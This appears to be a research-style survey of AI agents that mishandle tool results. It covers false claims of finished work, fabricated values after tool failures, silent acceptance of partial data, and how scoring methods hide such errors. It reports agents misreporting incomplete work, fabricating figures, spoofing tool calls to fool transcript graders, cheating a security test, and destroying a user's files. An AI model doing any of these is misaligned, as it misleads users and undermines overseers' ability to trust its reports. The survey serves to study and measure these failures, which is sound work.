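A robot's planner often doesn't know whether a skill worked. Suppose it writes "grasp the cup, move to the table, release the cup". If the cup slips during the grasp, the robot can still carry out the other two skills with an empty gripper, and the planner may report that the cup is on the table. A placeholder doesn't help, because the later steps depend on whether the robot is holding the cup, not on a returned value. The harness needs a check after the grasp, such as a reading from a force sensor in the gripper.

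Software agents also assume that an action worked, even when they can see that it failed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send new passwords to two people in a simulated office. After messaging Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark, but it combined a click and a typed name into one invalid action and the page didn't change. The agent's next observation still showed the chat with Mike, but it carried on as if it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike. A planner therefore needs feedback after each step and has to use that feedback when choosing the next one.

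### False claims of finished work

None of these changes to the harness would prevent false claims in a planner's final report. OpenAI's o3 is a well-known early case. The research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version in April 2025. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Transluce's report as evidence that agents claim actions they never took.

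*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents made false claims in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each conversation, the agent had to change a company's records, and a program compared the final state with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 36% of these failures, or about 6% of all conversations, the agent claimed success in its last message, for instance by saying that a refund had gone through.

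The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It also varied by setting, at 45% in the airline tasks, 47% in the shop tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the outcome independently, which may have prevented false claims. But telecom is a single setting with 15 false claims, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

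Not all of these cases involve invented actions. Advani labelled each run by the wording of its last message and its failed outcome, so the label could also cover a run in which the agent issued the refund but left out a second change.

Advani also looked at older models, including GPT-4o, on tasks with personal apps such as email and music. In these tasks, the agent records either "success" or "fail" when it finishes. Agents recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analyzed. The figure excludes two of the four harness designs, one planning step by step and one planning in advance, because agents in those designs recorded success every time they finished, so their status didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

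### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve newer models on work that was tedious but possible. An agent had to review at least 100 files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how it had scoped the review. Everything fit into each model's context, and the tools worked. The proprietary models ran in their developers' coding harnesses. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result.

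Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those incomplete reviews:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
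| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues built large, interconnected collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may make Anthropic's models look worse.

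Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of the model that work on a part of the task. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%.

Other studies of coding agents show how a report can go beyond the work without inventing a whole action. Often the agent did run a check, but the check didn't cover what it then claimed:

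- In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done".
- In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a program whose final version it had never run. It had tested only earlier versions. All nine unsupported reports that the study found claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.
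- *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked for a full recheck of a feature. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were complete, and the feature then crashed because a database column was missing.

Developers of the main models now track this problem, but they measure it differently. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. It also describes a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written.

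*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the agency Digital Applied's reading of an earlier Anthropic card, quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 misled the user in 75% of its incomplete reviews. The two tests measure different things, so a low rate on code summaries doesn't show that a model will report honestly on a long review.

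### Why models report work they haven't done

The harness is a convincing explanation for answers written before a call runs, but it can't explain the file reviews, where the tools worked and the agents could have opened the remaining files.

One proposed cause is that training rewards reports that look successful. If a grader sees only the final report, a model that claims a complete review may score higher than one that admits its review is incomplete. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders of this kind. OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The explanation could still be right, because training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

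Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may have been too easy. If a model always finished the work during training, habitually claiming completion would have earned the same reward as reporting accurately. The difference would show only later, on longer tasks. If graders are the problem, they need to see what the agent did, but if easy tasks are the problem, training also needs tasks that the model often leaves unfinished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and both could be true.

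More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false claims. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview had the highest rate of false claims, and its written reasoning contained arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. Other differences between the models could explain the high rate, so this is weak evidence that reasoning causes false claims.

Giving graders the full transcript may not be enough either. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to cheat on a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. A grader can rely on a transcript only if the harness records tool results somewhere the model can't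 write to.

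## Invented and altered values after a tool has responded

Even when `query_orders` runs, the planner can put the wrong revenue in the email. The tool might return an error because its database is down, and the planner might write a figure anyway. The tool might return only two of the three orders with a success status, so the planner adds up $2,000 and reports €1,800. Or the tool might return all three orders correctly, and the planner might leave one out or miscopy an amount.

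The first two results could look like this:

```json
{"status": "error", "message": "Request timed out"}

{"status": "ok", "data": {"orders": [{"order": "A-101", "usd": 1200},
                                     {"order": "A-102", "usd": 800}]}}
```

The first is a *signalled failure*, because the result shows that the call failed. The second is an *unsignalled failure*, because its status is "ok" but its content is missing, damaged, incomplete or out of date. Some unsignalled failures are still easy to spot, such as an amount that reads `[REDACTED]`. The missing order above is a silent failure, because nothing in the result shows that an order is missing.

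### When the tool reports an error

Arham Sethi and colleagues, in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how a model answers when its tool can't supply what the user wants. They wrote 1,024 requests to 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank and a company's stock records. Each request asked for one exact value that only the tool could provide. The harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call, including retries, returned the same unusable result.

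Gemini 2.5 Pro then sorted the responses into four groups. In the examples below, a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns a success status and the value `#Zx!!`.

| Label | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so it can't give the balance |
| Unfaithful refusal | It isn't able to access account balances (false, since the tool exists for that purpose) |
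| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!`, with no warning |

Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals *dishonest*, although the test doesn't measure intent. If $N_F$ of $N$ responses are fabrications and $N_U$ are unfaithful refusals, the dishonest rate is

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

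The main results cover 688 of the requests. The other 336 are for something outside the tool's description, so a model could truthfully refuse them by citing the tool's limits.

The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. Its deployment prompt, written to resemble one a company might use, instructed it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. None of the 172 responses that followed a server error or a timeout, the two kinds of failure signalled to the model, were dishonest.

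Agents on longer tasks are less reliable after an error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer that the agent can still reach another way if a call fails. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. A program makes one chosen call fail in one of nine ways. This is *fault injection*, which means deliberately corrupting a call or a result to see how the agent responds. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on half of the retries, and the other six faults never do.

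Four agents, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, made 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. In the table, "fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. "Honest failure" means it reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Error reported? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
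|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Yes | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Yes | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | Yes | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Yes | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
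| All faults | | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Of the nine faults, partial data led to the most fabrication by far. About half of all fabricated answers came from runs in which the fault reported an error.

These agents fabricated after timeouts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did with the deployment prompt. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the plan is a single call, so after a tool error the model has nothing else to report. In the longer tasks, the agent keeps opening files and doing calculations after the error, and any of these steps can produce a wrong total. Kaynar and colleagues count every wrong value as a fabrication, so some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes that had little to do with the tool error. The models also differ, and no experiment has run the same model on both sets of tasks.

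Whether the model has another source for the answer also seems to matter. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked small open-weight models factual questions that they might be able to answer from training, and had the tool return an error. When the error stated that the service was unavailable, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters declined to answer in 74% to 99.5% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B declined after 89% of these errors, but after only 43% of timeouts and the same share of permission errors. Llama-3.1-8B declined after 88% of both "service unavailable" errors and timeouts, but after only 51% of permission errors.

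Answering from memory can help the user. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without a tool, it gave the correct answer 35% of the time after a permission error and 9% of the time after a "service unavailable" error. But on questions it had got wrong, it declined to answer 54% of the time after the permission error, instead of 90%.

An agent can sometimes repair the cause of an error. In Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, the harness blocked agents from changing the permissions of a file they couldn't read. Without that block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. On a company's server, somebody may have set those permissions on purpose, so a developer would have to decide whether changing them counts as recovery or as a breach.

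### When a failed call looks like a success

In Sethi and colleagues' test, nearly all the dishonest responses came after the tool returned a success status. The table compares the deployment prompt with a neutral one that gave no instruction about the tool's output. Each percentage is based on 86 responses, so differences of a few points mean little.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
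|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the required field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 45.3% fabrication rate counts both invented values and unusable content repeated as if it were the answer. A bank customer can tell that something is wrong if the reported balance is "[REDACTED]", but not if it is $4,182.30. The rate therefore overstates how often a user would end up believing a false figure. Models hardly ever warned the user in either case, and the judge found only one hedged answer across 5,111 responses.

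Part of the problem lies in the prompts. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of gpt-oss, also fabricated more with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 points. An instruction to answer from the tool's output doesn't cover cases where the output contains no answer. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts that come with nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for developers, and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts and found a dishonest rate of about 12% with smolagents, 13% with LlamaIndex and 25% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The comparison is rough because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler procedure without a live tool loop.

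Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise these failures when it had to look for them. Instructing it to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut its dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

A result with missing rows is harder to recognise because the remaining rows are real. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, an agent had to add up the revenue in a file, but the faulty call returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. Every number the agent used came from a tool, so checking only that the figures had a source would miss the error.

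All four agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only 5.5% of its runs overall but in 27.2% of those with partial data. The rates are probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's result was unchanged, for instance because it had only one row to begin with.

The two studies appear to disagree about incomplete data because they truncated it differently. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap where the answer should be, and 3.5% of responses were dishonest. Kaynar and colleagues removed some of the rows an agent needed for a calculation. The remaining rows still gave a plausible total, and 38.3% of answers were fabricated. In the March task, the first kind of truncation would be an order with no amount, and the second would be the missing third order.

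Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. But the type of fault explained only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so neither predicts much about a single run. A larger test, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), is consistent with their conclusion, at least for tool output as a whole. It tested seven models by disturbing different parts of the tool-calling process, including the tool's interface, the user's request and the environment in which the tool ran. Changes to the tool's output were the main source of failure.

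Agents can overlook a failed action as well as bad data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported in July 2025 that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. The agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent went on to move files as if the folder existed. Slashdot reports that each moved file took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file survived.

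It isn't clear whether the failed command returned an error. The agent told Gupta that the command had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess it made after the loss, and a model's account of its mistakes is weak evidence. Either way, listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the problem.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism behind the partial-data errors *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. A rival explanation is that agents repeatedly retry a failing call, fill their context with misleading material, and invent an answer as they run out of steps.

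Agents that retried more fabricated less often, which counts against the rival explanation. When a fault never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that retried it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs.

This is weaker support for silent ingestion than it looks. A call that returns partial or malformed data doesn't visibly fail, so almost all runs with such calls fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate. Without them, that rate would be roughly 14%. After permission and login errors, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, however often they retried.

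Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents repeated the specific call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Even this count doesn't prove that an agent accepted the data, since it could have noticed the problem and turned to another source. Repeating the call would not have produced better data, because the fault caused the same kind of damage each time.

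Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the content of the result. The task, the faulty call and the behaviour on retry stayed the same. The call returned either a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a statement that the data was unavailable, with 324 runs for each:

| Content of the result | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
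| Empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Data unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often when a tool returned partial data as when it clearly refused. They gave fewer correct answers with partial data, while the share of honest failures barely changed. This suggests that after a refusal agents looked for the data elsewhere, and many found it, but with partial data they saw no reason to look. The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a refusal, so its fabrications must also have some other cause.

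An instruction never to fabricate lowered fabrication after most errors, but with partial data the rate stayed about the same, at 40% against 38%. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

Writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice problems in a tool's response. When Kaynar and colleagues had agents call tools without writing any reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, from 38% to 52% with partial data, and from 16% to 28% with malformed data. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% against 45.5%), so agents without written reasoning gave false answers in place of honest failures.

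Kaynar and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation protects against silent ingestion. But fabrication also rose for every other fault when the models couldn't write out their reasoning, including permission errors that no agent could mistake for data, so reasoning seems to help with more than spotting incomplete results. The finding is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result on training models to reason, because this experiment removed the models' written reasoning without changing their training.

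### When the tool returns correct data

When a tool returns one correct value, most recent models report it correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In the 750 tasks that require a tool, the simulated tool returns a value that conflicts with what a model would probably remember, such as an unexpected share price. A model that answers with a different value has ignored the result, and one that adds details the tool never returned, such as a filing date, has fabricated output.

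The table gives the share of these tasks for seven of the models, as judged by majority vote among a rule-based program and two language models.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Didn't call the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
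| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the call was a much bigger problem than misusing the result. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in nearly two out of five tasks in which it called the tool.

Finance was the hardest field. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored the tool's result in 12.2% of finance tasks and 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company valuations interfere with models' use of the tool's figures. The percentages are probably somewhat high because they come from the rule-based program alone, which can mistake a correct paraphrase for an ignored result.

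Outside such a test, a model that doubts a strange share price may be right. In *MemToC*, Varlamov and colleagues separated cases where the model was right from cases where the tool was right. They asked each model a question without a tool, then asked it again with a tool result they knew to be right or wrong. When the model's own answer was wrong and the tool was right, the four instruction-tuned models switched to the tool's answer in 86% to 93% of cases. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. So these models mostly adopt the tool's answer, which corrects many of their mistakes but also introduces errors when the tool is wrong.

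Two people read 120 responses in which a model had repeated a wrong tool result, and the model never told the user that it had given a different answer before. It had given that earlier answer in a separate run, so it could have noticed the disagreement only from memory. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, kept its correct answer despite the wrong tool result in 21% of cases, more often than the small models did.

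Making a model more sceptical of its tools has drawbacks. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 points. But the model also used correct tool results 7 points less often and, after an actual tool error, declined to answer 61 points less often. The warning apparently made it rely more on memory in general.

Fine-tuning on examples of correct and incorrect tool results worked better for some models than for others. Gemma-2-9B kept 17 points more of its correct answers and also used correct tool results more often. Mistral-7B kept 42 points more of its correct answers, but its use of correct tool results fell by 28 points.

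These tests involve one short value. Tables are much harder because the model must reproduce every cell. Hoang (2026), in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, gave a travel agent's model correct lists of flights from two real services, and the model only had to present them to the user. In each of the three output formats tested, 11% to 13% of the cells were wrong. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. An abbreviated airline name may be harmless, but a wrong time could make a traveller miss a flight. The worst failures occurred with the longest lists, some of which lost rows without any notice.

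Hoang's second study follows conversations in which the user keeps narrowing down a list. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared two versions of a working agent that searches for flights bookable with reward points. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- In the *rewriting* version, the whole table enters the model's context. If the user asks for afternoon departures only, the model picks out the rows and writes them as a new table.
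- In the *stored* version, the harness keeps the table outside the context. The model writes only the arguments of a filter, and a program selects the rows and sends them straight to the user's screen.

A turn counted as correct only if the table had the right number of rows and every compared field matched. The rewriting version got 45.7% of 339 turns right, and the stored version got 92.3%. When Hoang gave partial credit for matching fields, the rewriting version scored 82.7% and the stored version 98.2%.

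The length of the table had the largest effect. Hoang took the flight lists for six routes, varied how many rows from the top of each list the agent received, and always asked for the afternoon departures. The rewriting version was right 83% of the time with 5 rows and 6% of the time with 100. The stored version was right in all 93 of these runs. Some of the decline may come from errors in choosing rows rather than copying them, because the model had to work out for itself which flights left in the afternoon.

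Stronger models handled longer tables. On one route, GPT-4o-mini began to fail with fewer than 10 rows, Claude Haiku 4.5 between 10 and 25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors up to 25 rows, but was right only half the time with 198 rows. These are all older models, and the table length at which a current one would fail is unknown. The three orders in the March task would probably stay unaltered, but a list of 240 orders might not.

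Hoang checked all 99 failed turns from one set of tests on table length. In 96 of them, nearly every value in the rows was correct, but the table contained the wrong set of rows. In one conversation, the model showed 55 flights when it should have shown 74. The user then asked for the afternoon flights, and the model returned 45 instead of 11. Altered values were rarer and harder to detect. In 25 of 943 turns, the model corrupted an identifier, such as a flight number, inside an otherwise real table. It invented a whole table only when a search had delivered nothing.

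GPT-4o-mini often broke the table's format partway through, an error that a program can detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes left out the table but gave the correct number of flights in its summary.

Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the company uses the stored version. The correct answers also came from the same filter program that the stored version relies on, so a fault in that program would count only against the rewriting version. Hoang checked the 99 failures against the original data, which makes it unlikely that such a fault explains the gap between the two versions.

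Storing the table outside the model protects the values in it, but the model still chooses what to request. In 22 of the stored version's 26 failed turns, the model wrote the wrong filter arguments, and the user received a table of real flights that didn't match the request.

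## How one wrong argument changes the final answer

If the planner calls `query_orders` for March 2025, the database returns real orders from the wrong year. Every later step then works normally, and the accountant receives a plausible figure in euros. The tool result lists order numbers and amounts but no dates, so the planner is unlikely to detect the error.

Ordinary runs don't reliably show how often a wrong argument affects the final answer, because planners may choose wrong arguments mostly on tasks that are hard for other reasons. Gurram avoided this problem by deliberately causing the error.

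### The paired experiment

Seven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, attempted each task twice. In one of the two runs, the harness replaced one argument of the first tool call with a value that the schema allowed but was wrong for the task. For example, if a user asks about the weather in London and the planner writes a correct call, the harness changes "London" to "Manchester" before the tool receives it. The task and the model are the same in both runs, so any consistent difference in errors comes from the substitution.

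Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). The substitution turned 286 right answers into wrong ones. In another 47 pairs the answer changed from wrong to right, which gives an idea of how much the models vary from run to run.

This average includes many runs in which the planner never made a valid call, so the wrong argument had no effect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the share of wrong answers rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less reliable because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the substitution. For example, it would exclude a run in which the planner detected the problem but then wrote a malformed call.

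The 286 altered runs that went from right to wrong ended in several ways:

| Outcome of the altered run | Runs |
|---|---|
| The planner never repeated the call with the right argument | 157 |
| It left the task incomplete | 48 |
| It refused to answer | 39 |
| It invented a result | 27 |
| Its answer contained wrong values for another reason | 9 |
| It wrote a malformed call | 6 |

In 152 of the 157 runs in the first row, the planner's own arguments were correct, so the only wrong argument was the one the harness introduced. The scoring counts an uncorrected argument as an error whatever the answer contains, so all 157 runs count as failures. In 135 of them, the answer also reported values that the correct tool result did not support. Counting the other 22 as right would lower the overall estimate by about 2 points.

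Some of the 286 failures would not mislead a user. A planner that refuses to answer does less harm than one that reports Manchester's weather as London's, but both count as failures here.

The experiment measures what happens once a wrong argument reaches a tool, but not how often planners produce wrong arguments, because the harness supplied them. It may also overstate how often planners would recover from their own mistakes. A planner that wrote "London" and received a result for Manchester can detect the mismatch, whereas the result would match the request if the planner had written "Manchester" by mistake.

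The tasks were also short, with a single substitution in the first call, so the experiment can't show how errors build up over a long plan. The harness didn't give the models the tools' argument schemas, which led to many malformed calls. When Gurram added the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Four checks on one answer

The 22-point estimate comes from a *validator*, a program that scores each run by fixed rules without using a language model. The tools are simulated, so the program can run the correct calls again and compare their results with the trace. Suppose it is 17°C in London and 12°C in Manchester, and after the substitution the planner answers, "It is 12°C in London." The validator makes four checks:

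| Check | What it compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tools that ran with the tools the task needs | Pass: the weather tool ran |
| Parameters | The arguments the tools received with the correct ones | Fail: the tool received "Manchester" |
| State | The system's records after the run with the correct records | Pass: a weather query changes nothing |
| Answer | The values in the answer with the correct tool results | Fail: the London result says 17°C |

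The state check matters more when a task changes something, such as adding an appointment to a calendar.

The tools check is useful even when the answer is right. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model had to read values from technical datasheets. The harness forced the output into the answer format from the first token, which prevented the model from calling a tool. The model still gave the right value, with invented source text, and passed the accuracy check. Only the record of tool calls showed that it had never opened the document.

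### The same runs under other scoring methods

Many tests of agents score only the final answer. One method looks for words from a reference text in the answer, and another asks one or more language models to judge it. Gurram applied both methods to the same 1,085 pairs:

| Scoring method | Wrong, normal run | Wrong, altered run | Change | Change where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
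| Three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as sole judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | -3.2 | -9.6 |

The confidence interval from the three judges includes zero, so a researcher who used them could reasonably have concluded that a wrong argument hardly matters. With text matching, wrong arguments would have appeared to help.

Text matching missed the errors because the reference texts described the task without giving the answer. If the reference is "Report the temperature in London", then "It is 12°C in London" contains the right words even if the temperature is wrong. This doesn't explain why text matching's error rate fell.

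The group of three judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both kinds of run, which left few right answers that could turn wrong. They still detected some effect, finding an increase in errors where the altered call ran cleanly and no clear change where neither run used a tool. For DeepSeek-V3, however, they estimated a 6.3-point fall in errors, while the validator found a 32.6-point rise.

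Their verdicts also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Gurram tried several judges and prompts, agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

We have good reason to trust the validator more than the human reviewers, though not completely. It disagreed with the majority of the three reviewers in 18 cases. The correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the reviewers in none, probably because the reviewers had worked from the same vague reference texts. However, Gurram developed some of the validator's rules while looking at the data it later scored. In 38% of the tasks it could check, the stored solution also contradicted the user's request, so a validator can easily enforce a wrong answer unless somebody checks the solutions first.

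*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) also describes a case in which judges missed an error that the trace revealed. Two language models gave an agent's plausible answer scores of at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended. A program that checked the trace gave the answer 0. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

Judges do better when they have the tool calls. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model judge generally detected when agents claimed success without doing the work. For example, one agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, and the judge detected that the call contained no attachment.

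Finding the step that caused a failure is harder. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 alone diagnosed failed runs with only 18.15% accuracy. They also point out that a capable agent may repair an early error, so the first mistake in a trace isn't necessarily the one that caused the failure.

### Why a model that rarely runs tools can look robust

The choice of scoring method also changes which models look good. The table's middle columns show how often each model was right in normal runs, and the last column shows the increase in errors after the substitution, as measured by the validator.

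| Model | Right by text matching | Right by validator | Increase in errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 77.1% | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 66.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 56.5% | 33.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 47.1% | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 32.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 5.6% | 0.6 |

The accuracy figures come from 306 runs per model and the increases from 175 pairs, except for o3-mini, which has only 35 of each.

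Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of the normal runs, because it usually wrote a call and a final answer together and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Text matching still passed 63.4% of its answers because they named the right city or calendar event, but the validator passed 5.6%.

The same behavior makes Gemini-2.0-Flash seem almost unaffected by wrong arguments. In 165 of the 175 runs where the harness was set to alter an argument, no tool ran, so there was no call to alter. The model was also wrong about 95% of the time without any substitution, so wrong arguments could add few errors. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis concluded that the model "rejected" 95% of the wrong arguments.

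GPT-4o-mini's small increase has a similar cause. It ran no call in 95 of its 175 altered runs, and in 79 it wrote at least one malformed call. Only one of its pairs is among the 376 in which the altered call ran cleanly. Anyone testing robustness therefore needs to report how often each model ran the altered call, or include only tasks the model can solve without interference.

### Scoring by the final state

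An evaluation can also check the records that the agent was supposed to change, instead of relying on the wording of its answer. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. An agent that changes the wrong reservation fails even if its last message is convincing.

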